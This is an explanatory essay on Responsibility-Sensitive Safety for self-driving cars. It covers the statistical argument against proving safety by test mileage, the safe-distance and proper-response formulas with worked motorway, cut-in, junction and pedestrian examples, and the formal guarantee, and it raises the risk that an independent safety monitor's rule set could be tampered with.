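# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as an Independent Safety Monitor for Automated Driving, and the Risk of Tampering with Its Rules

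## Why a self-driving car might need a second system to check it

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules that define how much room a car must keep from other road users and what it must do when it has too little. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published the rules in 2017 for automated vehicles (AVs), which drive themselves for all or part of a trip. The rules can be part of the driving software or run in a safety monitor, a separate device or program that checks the driving software's commands and replaces the dangerous ones. Whether a car needs such a monitor depends on how well anyone can show that the driving software is safe without it.

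### Sensing, planning and acting

Engineers usually divide the work of a self-driving car into three stages: sensing, planning and acting. In sensing, cameras, radar and other instruments collect data, and the perception system turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. In planning, also called driving policy, the system makes decisions such as whether to change lanes or overtake the car ahead. Acting turns those decisions into steering, throttle and brake commands. The main driving system that does all this is called the controller.

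Much of a modern controller is machine-learned. Instead of writing a rule for recognising a cyclist at dusk, developers fit a large statistical model to examples until it recognises cyclists well enough. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026), a keynote talk by a researcher at City St George's, University of London, treats both perception and planning as machine-learned components that a safety assessor has to model. This makes the assessor's job harder, because engineers can't trace a requirement to the lines of code that meet it, as they can in conventional software. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, also says that a system developed through data lacks transparency, and that if an AV kills someone, people need to know why.

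They thought sensing was the easier stage to check. A developer can record many hours of driving, label what was really on the road, and count what perception missed without putting a car back in traffic. Redundancy also helps, because if two independent subsystems can each detect any given object, each needs less proof on its own.

Planning is hard to test on recorded traffic because other drivers react to what the self-driving car does. A recording made with an earlier planner doesn't show how they would react to a new one that brakes later or merges more boldly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this to the human driving test, which takes place on real roads for much the same reason.

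### Functional safety and nominal safety

A self-driving car can be dangerous because something in it breaks, or because it makes a bad decision while working exactly as designed. Functional safety concerns hardware failures and software bugs. The car industry has a mature standard for it, ISO 26262, which sets targets for hardware failure rates and prescribes how teams should specify, develop and test software. Nominal safety concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when every component is running without error, since such a car can still pull out in front of a lorry.

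Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues held that functional safety is necessary but far from sufficient, and that in 2017 no standard existed for nominal safety, which RSS attempts to provide. That has changed somewhat. Popov's list of current standards includes ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", and UL 4600, on the evaluation of autonomous products. But he also points out that ISO 26262 still covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic parts, not the AV as a whole, and he describes how to show that an AV is safe enough for public roads as an open research problem.

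### The argument against proof by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued, mostly with arithmetic, that letting a car drive and counting its crashes cannot show that it decides well enough to avoid the crashes that matter most.

Suppose a car causes a fatal accident with probability p in any hour of driving, and testers drive it for 1/p hours. The chance that they see no fatal accident is (1 − p) raised to the power 1/p. The 2017 paper proves that this is at least e⁻², or about 14%, and for very small p it is close to e⁻¹, or about 37%. So a car with the fatal accident rate the testers hoped to rule out has more than a one in three chance of finishing with a clean record, and they need more than 1/p hours to distinguish it from a car that never crashes.

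"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the human rate at about 10⁻⁶ fatal accidents per hour of driving, or one per million hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a self-driving car would have to drive at least 30 million miles to support a claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The paper assumes that society will not accept machines that kill as often as people do, and will want a rate a thousand times lower, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting that claim would take 30 billion miles. If the developer then changes one line of the planning code, the mileage count has to restart, because no one can know from the old miles whether the change has introduced a new way to fail.

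Mobileye's arithmetic is, if anything, lenient. A year earlier, Kalra and Paddock had concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a failure, which would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is about nine times Mobileye's 30 million. A factor of three comes from the confidence level, since ruling out a rate p with 95% confidence takes roughly 3/p trials rather than 1/p. The other factor of three comes from Mobileye's round number for the human death rate, which is about three times RAND's. By RAND's method, demonstrating the thousandfold improvement would take about 275 billion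 miles.

The thousandfold improvement is more open to question than the point about changed code, which holds whatever the target. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* calls it a reasonable assumption about what society will accept, based on air bags and aviation, and gives 10⁻⁹ as the probability that a wing spontaneously detaches in mid-air. The public may insist on that standard, but if a tenfold improvement were enough, the same calculation would give 300 million miles, which is a lot of driving but no longer an absurd amount.

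The shortcuts also have problems. Some developers have counted disengagements, the occasions when a human safety driver has to take over, because near-accidents are more frequent than accidents and so easier to measure. But easy roads produce few disengagements, and the relation between near-accidents and accidents may well break down in the rare hard cases. Others test against a catalogue of scenarios, and have to assume that a car which passes those will pass similar ones. Simulation looks more promising because a computer can drive billions of virtual miles, but the 2017 paper argues that a simulator's accuracy for one driving policy does not guarantee its accuracy for another. For example, a simulator might predict the accident rate of an old policy almost perfectly, while a new policy, once in a hundred million times, does something odd enough to confuse human drivers and cause a crash.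 The simulator can miss that crash because its developers had no reason to model how people respond to the odd manoeuvre.

### What the mileage shows in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some cities. Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, passed 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026 and had reached 14 cities by September. It also describes driverless services in several Chinese cities, Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Waymo reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

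Independent researchers found a smaller but still large gap on a broader class of crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the incident reports that companies must file with the US government and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their data cover about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. They caution that the result may not hold for other companies or for places where Waymo does not yet operate. They also caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They could not have made the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, which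 publish little or no mileage data.

We have already learned a good deal about injuries from road mileage, so the 2017 argument does not prove that road data are worthless. But Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. At RAND's human rate, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just have reached the 95% confidence threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes several fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in Arizona in 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and died. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so we cannot simply exclude these crashes from the comparison. Waymo's total is also less than 1%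 of the 30 billion miles needed for the 10⁻⁹ target.

Software changes also remain a problem. Waymo's published figures pool the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few miles per release to conclude much. To judge whether a new release is safe, the company relies on other evidence, which it gathers into a safety case: a structured argument, with test results and acceptance criteria, that the system is safe enough to put on public roads without a driver. This seems the right approach, and it means accepting most of what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to establish, which is that miles driven cannot by themselves show that the next release is safe.

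Popov objects to summing up a car's safety as a single probability of an accident per mile, because that probability differs between sunshine and heavy rain, or between types of road. The 2017 paper touches on this further difficulty only briefly, when it warns about miles on empty roads. In Popov's models, the estimate of a fleet's safety can get worse even without an accident, if the fleet has begun to spend more time in conditions where it has little experience.

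Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets only. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and suspended freeway service in May 2026 after cars had tried to drive through construction sites, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeway in July. Then three of its cars entered a restricted construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, and the company paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and service on city streets continues. Waymo had driven a couple of hundred million miles on city streets with little warning of the problem, and it took more freeway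 driving to show that the summer's fix was incomplete.

### A monitor, an adversary and a question

If nobody can fully verify the controller, a developer might try to verify something smaller, a safety monitor that checks the controller's commands. The controller can be arbitrarily large and opaque as long as each command has to pass a check simple enough for people to understand and prove things about.

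RSS is a natural candidate for the check. Popov describes it as a set of deterministic rules, built from physics and geometry, that should eliminate crashes if everyone on the road followed them, or at least make blame easier to assign. In Mobileye's plain-language version the rules tell a car to keep its distance from the car in front, not to cut in recklessly, to yield even when it has right of way if another driver fails to, to take care where it cannot see, and to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. The 2017 paper does not insist on a separate monitor; its authors designed RSS to be indifferent to how anyone implements it. But a separate monitor has an attraction that the mileage argument brings out. When the developer retrains the controller, the monitor's rules stay the same, and so does whatever people have proved about them. The count does not go back to zero,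 or not all the way. (This supposes that the monitor receives a true picture of the road, which is no small thing to suppose.)

A safety case can then rely on the argument that, although the controller may err, the monitor will catch the errors that would cause a crash. The more the case relies on the monitor, the more it matters that the monitor applies the right rules.

Those rules can change. RSS contains formulas, but also parameters, such as how hard a car can brake, whose values were left for discussion with regulators. The monitor's rule set consists of the formulas, the parameter values, the situations they apply to and the responses they require. Somebody approves a rule set, and a copy of it goes into the vehicle. Integrity here means that the copy in the vehicle still matches the approved one. In car engineering, the word has an older meaning, which is that a system operates without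 faults. A monitor can have integrity in the older sense but not in this one, because sound hardware will carry out a corrupted rule as reliably as a correct one.

Functional safety deals mainly with components that wear out and bugs that testers miss, and engineers can often estimate how frequently these occur. The choices of an adversary, a person or group that sets out to make a system fail, do not follow a failure rate. Popov puts malicious actors among the "unknown unknowns" that make AV safety harder to assess. If an adversary tampers with the rule set, say by shortening the distance the car must keep, the monitor still checks commands but approves some that it should have stopped. In terms of the mileage argument, this is an untested software change in the one component whose rules were supposed to stay fixed. A safety case that rests on the monitor therefore also depends on protecting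 its rules from tampering.

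## The RSS rules: safe distance and proper response

RSS starts from the duty of care, a principle of tort law under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Reasonable care cannot mean ruling out every crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a busy motorway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them steers into it, the car cannot avoid a crash, and a rule against ever being in that position would prevent it from driving at all. A careful driver therefore assumes that other people will behave badly only within limits, which RSS defines numerically, and stays ready for anything within those limits.

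The reasoning begins with the five informal principles already mentioned, which Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) illustrates with everyday examples. Numbered for reference, they are:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be cautious where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid every crash you can, unless avoiding it would cause another.

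Words such as "recklessly" and "cautious" have no units, so nobody can program a car with them directly. Hasuo's theoretical introduction, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), explains that RSS replaces them with a safety condition and a proper response for each kind of traffic scenario. The safety condition is a test on present positions and speeds, usually a minimum distance. The proper response is a manoeuvre, usually braking. The two must be chosen so that, if the condition holds now, a car that begins the proper response now will not crash, provided that others stay within the assumed limits. This lets a computer check future safety from present positions and speeds. Hasuo also notes that the AV has to obey the five principles and that the safety proofs assume everyone else does too.

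### The gap to the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe gap between two cars driving the same way in one lane, the rear car at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The gap is safe if the rear car could still stop behind the front car in the following worst case. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that RSS assumes of it. The rear car accelerates at a_max throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at only b_min, the least braking that the rule permits, until it stops.

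The minimum safe gap is the distance the rear car covers in this case, minus the distance the front car covers:

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

During the response time ρ, the rear car travels v_r ρ at its current speed, plus ½ a_max ρ² from accelerating. It is then moving at v_r + a_max ρ. A car braking at a steady rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the rear car's braking distance is (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2 b_min). We subtract the front car's braking distance, v_f²/(2 b_max), because the front car keeps moving while it brakes, which leaves the rear car more room. If the front car is much faster, the result can be negative, in which case the formula gives zero.

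b_min is a commitment that the rear car will brake at least this hard. The name can be misread as the weakest braking the car is capable of. Hasuo describes b_min as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the car can usually brake harder.

The proper response follows from the same scenario. Once the gap falls below d, the rear car may keep accelerating at up to a_max for at most ρ. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is stationary, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

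### A worked example at motorway speed

Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. Hasuo gives ρ = 0.3 s, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s² as example values. During the response time the rear car covers 9 m at its original speed and another 9 cm through acceleration. It is then moving at 30.6 m/s and needs 117.05 m to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 m. The safe gap is therefore

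9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25 ≈ 69.9 m.

At 30 m/s that is a gap of 2.3 seconds, within the two to three seconds that, according to Mobileye, instructors teach new drivers to leave. German drivers customarily keep a shorter distance, half their speed in km/h taken as metres, which would be 54 m at this speed.

Most of the 69.9 m comes from the difference in braking. Even if the rear car reacted instantly, it would need 56.25 m, because it brakes half as hard as the car in front. The response time adds the other 13.6 m. The rear car would cover 9 m in that time at constant speed, and the assumed acceleration adds 4.6 m, nearly all of it because a car that has sped up needs more distance to stop.

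Changing one value at a time gives an idea of how sensitive the result is.

| Change | Safe gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9 m |
| ρ from 0.3 to 1 s | 102.8 m |
| a_max from 2 to 3.5 m/s² | 73.4 m |
| b_min from 4 to 5 m/s² | 46.5 m |
| b_max from 8 to 12 m/s² | 88.6 m |

Raising b_min, the minimum braking assumed for the rear car, by 1 m/s² shortens the gap by a third. The b_max row is also realistic. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, reports that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². But it suggests starting values of 8 m/s² for b_max and 4 m/s² for b_min, both from a rule of thumb used in German driving schools.

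A higher b_max covers more of what the car in front might do, but it makes the AV keep a longer distance. If the front car could stop instantly, the AV would have to treat every car ahead as a stationary object and keep 126 m away in our example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to set the values, because doing so is a public decision about what drivers may expect of each other. A working group on behavioural safety at the IEEE, an engineering standards body, did part of this work in 2022 when it published IEEE 2846, a standard that sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of safety models have to consider.

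The assumed acceleration has little effect in the table only because the response time is short. For two cars in a city at 50 km/h with a response time of two seconds, Intel calculates that the rear car needs a gap of about 40 m if it cannot accelerate during those two seconds, and about 80 m if it can accelerate at 4 m/s². With Intel's suggested starting values for an AV, a response time of 1 s and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², the gap in our motorway example rises to 116 m.

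The response time ρ also depends on where the vehicle's planning runs. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) study cars that send some of their planning to a remote server over a mobile network. The network delay lengthens ρ, so a gap that is safe with on-board planning can be dangerous with remote planning. While the server is planning, their system checks whether the gap is safe at the longer response time. If it is not, the car gets its on-board planner ready. If the gap is also too short for the on-board response time plus the time needed to switch, the car returns to on-board planning and brakes.

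### Why it is enough to check the start and the standstill

The formula compares where the two cars stop. In principle, they could touch before stopping and then separate again, so the proof has to rule that out.

The gap grows while the front car is faster and shrinks while the rear car is faster. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car first accelerates and then brakes at b_min, which is smaller. Once the rear car is faster, it therefore stays faster until it stops. The gap can grow, shrink, or grow and then shrink, but it cannot shrink and then grow, so it is smallest either at the start or at standstill. The gap is positive at the start unless the cars are already touching, and the formula ensures that it is positive at standstill. Hasuo presents the same argument as four possible patterns of the two cars' speeds over time. Less extreme behaviour is also safe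 because a front car that brakes more gently than b_max is further ahead at every moment, and a rear car that brakes harder than b_min is further back.

All of this requires b_min to be smaller than b_max. A developer could break that condition with good intentions, for example by entering 8 m/s² for an AV with excellent brakes and 4 m/s² for the old lorry it is following. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, and the AV has a response time of 1 s, during which it accelerates at 2 m/s². The formula returns a safe gap of zero because the AV's stopping point is well short of the lorry's. But during the response time the AV gains 3 m on the lorry and ends up 6 m/s faster, and it gains another 4.5 m before its better brakes cancel the difference in speed. It therefore needs a gap of 7.5 m. With a smaller gap, the AV would hit the lorry before either vehicle stopped, and the formula misses this because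 it compares only their stopping points.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this gap in the original analysis and proposed a longer formula to cover it. Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, then showed that the longer formula left out a condition. The mid-braking collision can occur only if the rear car would stop before the front car does. Without that condition, the formula sometimes gives too long a distance, 38.2 m instead of 32.2 m in one of their examples. A developer can avoid the problem more simply by setting b_min below b_max. This restricts only the values entered in the formula, so an AV's real brakes can still be better than b_min, though the car will then leave a larger gap than it otherwise would.

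With the condition in place, the formula is on firm ground as mathematics. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof by computer. They also proved that the distance is the smallest that works: if the cars start any closer than d, however slightly, the worst case ends in a collision. (How much such a proof promises on a real road is a separate matter, for the next section.)

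### Sideways distance

Cars in neighbouring lanes drive side by side all day with no gap at all along the road, and what keeps them apart is the distance between their sides. RSS defines a safe lateral distance in much the same way as the longitudinal one. Let the left-hand car have sideways speed v₁ and the right-hand car v₂, counting movement to the right as positive. In the worst case both cars accelerate towards each other at a_lat for the response time and then brake sideways at b_lat until neither is moving sideways. At the end, their sides must still be a small margin μ apart. If we write u₁ = v₁ + a_lat ρ and u₂ = v₂ − a_lat ρ for the sideways speeds at the end of the response time, the safe lateral distance is

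d_lat = μ + max(0, (v₁ + u₁)ρ/2 + u₁²/(2 b_lat) − [(v₂ + u₂)ρ/2 − u₂²/(2 b_lat)]).

Here (v₁ + u₁)/2 is the left-hand car's average sideways speed during the response time, and u₁²/(2 b_lat) is the distance it then needs to stop moving sideways. The expression in square brackets gives the same quantities for the right-hand car, with the signs reversed because it is moving left.

The margin μ is there because no car holds a perfectly straight line. For the same reason, RSS ignores small wobbles when it measures sideways speed. If a car returns to its present lateral position before straying more than μ/2 to either side, its sideways speed counts as zero. (Taken literally, this definition needs the car's next few moments as well as the present one, so software has to approximate it.)

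The lateral values have to be small, because much larger ones would make it a violation to drive past someone in the next lane. Intel suggests a_lat = 0.2 m/s², b_lat = 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 cm, with response times of 1 s for the AV and 2 s for human drivers. Suppose an AV and a human-driven car are running parallel, with no sideways speed. In the worst case the human-driven car moves over by 50 cm and the AV by 12.5 cm, so they need about 73 cm between them, including the margin. Two cars 2 m wide, each in the middle of a lane 3 m wide, are 1 m apart. Intel also considered using the same value for lateral acceleration and braking, but it would have had to be below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would then take almost eight seconds.

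All these formulas are written for a straight road. On a bend, the software first converts positions into lane coordinates, which measure a car's position along and across the lane. This conversion can distort speeds and accelerations. For instance, in a half-circle bend with an inner radius of 50 m and a lane 4 m wide, the outer edge is about 170 m long and the inner edge only 157 m. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, which describes how the library applies the rules, handles the distortion by using the least favourable position for each car, which adds some extra caution.

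### When danger begins and what it requires

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous for two cars only if the longitudinal and lateral distances between them are both too short. Cars side by side in separate lanes are too close longitudinally, and cars in a queue are too close laterally, but neither pair is in danger as long as the other distance is safe.

Danger begins when both the longitudinal and the lateral distance have become unsafe. If the lateral distance became unsafe last, the cars must brake sideways, and if the longitudinal distance did, they must brake along the road, because they still have room to stop in the direction that was safe until then. To brake sideways, each car must, after the response time, slow its sideways movement towards the other at a rate of at least b_lat until it has no sideways speed, and then move no closer sideways.

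A monitor therefore needs some memory. If two cars are 5 m apart lengthwise and half a metre apart sideways, one may have drifted towards the other's lane or driven up from behind, and the two cases require different responses. Intel's library stores the last non-dangerous state of each pair of vehicles and checks whether the lengthwise or sideways distance was safe then.

An AV works out its response to each nearby road user separately, then applies the strictest limit in each direction. This works only because the responses never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a well-meant rule that would create a conflict. If a front car also had to speed up a little whenever someone approached fast from behind, it could have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

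Oncoming traffic needs its own distance, because neither car is then "in front". Both have to stop, so their stopping distances add up instead of partly cancelling. With u₁ and u₂ now standing for each car's speed along the road after accelerating for ρ, and |v₂| for the speed of the car on the wrong side, the safe distance is

d = (v₁ + u₁)ρ/2 + u₁²/(2 b_correct) + (|v₂| + u₂)ρ/2 + u₂²/(2 b_min).

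The car in its proper lane may brake more gently, at b_correct, for which Intel suggests 3 m/s², compared with 4 m/s² for the other car. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, with the response time and acceleration from our earlier example, they need 291 m between them, about four times the following distance. Both must brake to a full stop.

Responsibility again depends on which distance failed last. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the rules to crash types catalogued by the US road safety agency, describes a car that swerves into the oncoming lane. If the other car is already too close, the lateral distance fails last, and the swerving car must steer back and is responsible if they collide. If it moved over while the other car was still far away, the longitudinal distance fails last. Both drivers then have time to stop, and both are responsible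 if neither does.

### A car cuts in

Suppose an AV is driving at 30 m/s in the middle of its lane. A car 20 m ahead in the lane to its left, also travelling at 30 m/s, begins to move over. The cars were already much closer than the safe longitudinal distance of 69.9 m, but this didn't matter while the lateral distance was safe. With Intel's lateral values and a one-metre lateral gap between the cars, the lateral distance becomes unsafe once the other car is drifting towards the AV at a little over 0.1 m/s, well before it reaches the lane marking.

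The situation becomes dangerous at that point, and because the lateral distance was the last to become unsafe, the car cutting in must stop moving sideways. The AV must not move towards that car, but it already complies by going straight. The basic rule does not require the AV to brake, and if the cars collide, the car that cut in is responsible.

An AV that did no more than this would be blameless but dangerous. The fifth principle therefore requires it to carry out an evasive manoeuvre, if a legal one exists, once the other driver has failed to respond properly. The AV assumes that the other car will keep its present acceleration and searches for a combination of braking and steering that avoids a collision and ends the dangerous situation. The manoeuvre is legal if the AV brakes no harder than b_max, stays within the lateral limits and starts it without neglecting its proper response to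 anyone else, so it can't avoid a car on its left by swerving into one on its right.

In this example, gentle braking can be enough. If the other car holds its speed and the AV brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds, the AV slows to 24 m/s and the gap opens to 29 m. With our earlier values, the safe gap at those speeds is 26.7 m, so the situation is no longer dangerous. But if the other driver cuts in and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the AV would hit the car if it braked at b_min. If the AV can also brake at 8 m/s² after 0.3 s at constant speed, it stops with 11 m to spare. The fifth principle can therefore require much harder braking than the basic rule ever does.

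If the other car had changed lanes 80 m ahead of the AV, the longitudinal distance would have been safe and the lane change would have created no danger. The AV would then have been the rear car. If the gap later fell below the safe distance, the AV would have to brake, because the longitudinal distance would be the last to become unsafe. RSS thus defines "recklessly" precisely, and a difference of a few metres can determine which driver has the duty to respond.

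The close cut-in is awkward for a monitor because the useful response comes entirely from the fifth principle. Intel states that its library does not perform evasive manoeuvres because it cannot yet predict where other cars will go or identify free road. A monitor built on the library as documented would restrict the AV's movement towards the other car and leave the braking to the controller.

### Right of way at junctions

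The ordinary lateral rule does not work at junctions, where lanes point in different directions. A car approaching on a side road has a high lateral speed relative to the main road, so cars on the main road would have to slow down for it even though the side road has a stop sign. RSS therefore takes into account each car's route there, the area where the routes cross, and which route has priority.

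The distance is safe as long as the car without priority could accelerate for its response time and still stop before entering the other car's route. The car with priority can then drive on normally. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car without priority must brake.

Sometimes the car that must give way can no longer stop in time, or is already sticking out into the road. RSS then treats whichever car is nearer to the crossing area as the front car. If the other car could stop behind it, the distance still counts as safe, and the other car must brake even if it has priority. This calculation applies the rule that "right of way is given, not taken". The same rule applies at traffic lights, where a driver with a green light has priority but must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so.

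The remaining cases include a car creeping past a stop line when another car can't stop behind it but can steer around it or pass the point where their routes cross before it arrives. The distance is safe if the time intervals in which each car could reach that point don't overlap. If the intervals begin to overlap, both cars must brake, both along the road and sideways.

Mobileye concedes that the rule can assign blame oddly. If a car without priority pulls out at a distance where the other driver could have stopped, and the other driver doesn't, the driver with priority is wholly responsible under RSS. Most people would blame the driver who pulled out, at least partly. Mobileye replies that RSS will never clear an AV that people would blame, because an AV with priority always yields when it has to. But this doesn't cover the case where the AV is the car pulling out. The AV is then cleared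 under RSS, even though Mobileye admits that people would often disagree. I take this to be a weakness in how RSS assigns blame more than in how it prevents crashes, since the AV's behaviour when it has priority is strict enough.

In a car park, which has no set routes, RSS compares every path each vehicle could take, within limits on how quickly it can change speed and direction. The vehicles must brake if their paths could meet.

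### Pedestrians and hidden road users

The same rules apply to pedestrians, with their own routes, priorities and parameter values. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, a pedestrian standing still could set off in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². She could then cover 50 cm before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. On a fast road with a pavement, cars have priority, and a driver may assume that a pedestrian standing beside the road will stay where she is. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake, but it is not responsible for hitting her if she steps out too late for it to stop.

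Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a safe distance of about 15 m for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, as does Mobileye. This looks like a mistake, because the calculation that gives 50 cm for a standing pedestrian gives about 5 m for the runner.

People the car cannot see pose a harder problem. Mobileye describes a child running out from behind a parked car. The AV's front camera first detects the child when the AV is 30 cm from the child's path, but even at 1 m/s a car needs more than 40 cm to stop. To be able to stop for every such child, an AV would have to pass every row of parked cars at less than walking pace.

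RSS avoids this with a further assumption about what is reasonable. The AV must allow for a hidden road user at any point it cannot see, but only for one moving below a speed limit that depends on the place and on who has priority. Once that road user comes into view, the ordinary rules apply. Mobileye's account of the pre-crash scenarios uses a different test for collisions with hidden pedestrians. The car must not have been driving unreasonably fast, it must have braked without first speeding up, and its average speed from the moment the pedestrian came into view must have been lower than the pedestrian's. The last condition is strict, since a car that hits a child running at 10 km/h passes only if it averaged less than 10 km/h. The two versions can give different results for the same collision, so a rule set has to specify which one it uses.

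On a motorway, the car in front may also hide a stationary car. To be ready for that, the AV in our example would have to keep 126 m back instead of 69.9 m. RSS instead lets the AV assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead, and so will brake in time. If that driver swerves away at the last moment, the AV must brake at once and, if the next lane is free, swerve as well. It may still hit the stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody in such a collision is clearly responsible, since the AV relied on an assumption that RSS allows, and the driver who broke the rules was not in the crash.

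## What the RSS guarantee promises and what it assumes

A car that obeys every RSS rule can still hit a stationary car that the vehicle ahead was blocking from view. The RSS guarantee must therefore be narrower than a promise not to crash. Descriptions of RSS often combine three claims that are better kept separate.

The strongest guarantee would be that an automated vehicle (AV) never crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because an AV in some situations, such as when hemmed in by other cars on a busy motorway, cannot always avoid being hit.

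The RSS guarantee is that the AV never causes a crash. This is partly true by definition. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make its proper response, so a car that always responds properly is never responsible for a crash it is in. A proof can't establish whether other people would assign responsibility the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for RSS to match how people interpret the law, but Mobileye itself expects disagreement about the car that pulls out at a junction.

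The last claim is that nobody would crash if everyone complied, which the 2017 paper calls "utopia". Unlike the promise about causing crashes, this is a substantive theorem. It is also useful on today's roads because it implies that if two road users collide in plain view of each other, at least one of them must have broken the rules.

### A rule as a condition and a response

Hasuo states the guarantee in a form that makes its parts easier to inspect. An RSS rule is a pair (C, P), where C is the safety condition and P is the proper response. The safety requirement is that whenever C holds, a car that executes P from that moment on has no collision. C works like a precondition in software verification, a statement that must be true before a program runs for the program to work correctly.

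Hasuo adds a responsibility requirement: a car executing P must itself respect the five informal principles. The two requirements work like a contract, in which each car's safety proof assumes that every other car behaves well, and the other cars' responsibility proofs support that assumption. Only the safety requirement is proved as a theorem in the strict sense. Hasuo argues informally for the responsibility requirement because the principles have no exact definition.

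Each pair covers one kind of traffic scenario, and a real trip needs a list of pairs, (C₁, P₁) to (Cₙ, Pₙ). A trip complies with the list if, at every moment, either some Cᵢ holds or the car is executing a Pᵢ that it began while Cᵢ still held. Hasuo proves that a compliant trip contains no collision. If Cᵢ holds, the cars are not touching at that moment, because the safety requirement covers Pᵢ from its first instant. If the car is executing Pᵢ, the requirement rules out a collision for as long as Pᵢ continues.

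The theorem no longer covers a car that begins its response too late, even if the car then brakes perfectly. The only delay allowed is the response time ρ, which has to cover everything between the gap becoming unsafe and the brakes taking hold, including the wait until the computer next checks the gap.

The list must also cover every moment of the trip. Hasuo expects a comprehensive list to take enormous effort because there are a huge number of scenarios and each needs its own proof, though each rule only has to be proved once. Some dangers may not fit the format. The RSS rules concern other road users, and a car could keep a safe distance from all of them while driving into a closed construction zone.

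### From one moment to a whole trip

The original proof for a single lane uses induction, which means showing that a statement holds at the start and that each step preserves it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the trip at times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. They show that the gap is safe at each of these times and that the rear car hits nobody between them.

Let t₁ be the moment the rear car first sets off. Before t₁ the car is stationary, so it has not run into anyone. The gap is safe at t₁ because the rules forbid the car to set off while the gap is unsafe.

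Now suppose the gap is safe at some later time tᵢ. If it stays safe for the rest of the trip, the cars cannot collide, because the gap has to become unsafe before they can touch. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car makes its proper response, and the safe distance leaves enough room for that. The response ends when either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops. In the first case, that moment is the next time on the list. In the second, the car may set off again only once the gap is safe, so the next time is when it sets off. Either way, the gap is safe again, as it was at tᵢ, and the argument repeats.

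Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to exclude what they call butterfly effects, in which a harmless-looking action later leads to an unavoidable crash that is the car's fault. Because of the induction, a planner does not have to search far into the future to rule them out. The same reasoning extends to several lanes and to junctions, one pair of road users at a time, because the responses to different road users never conflict.

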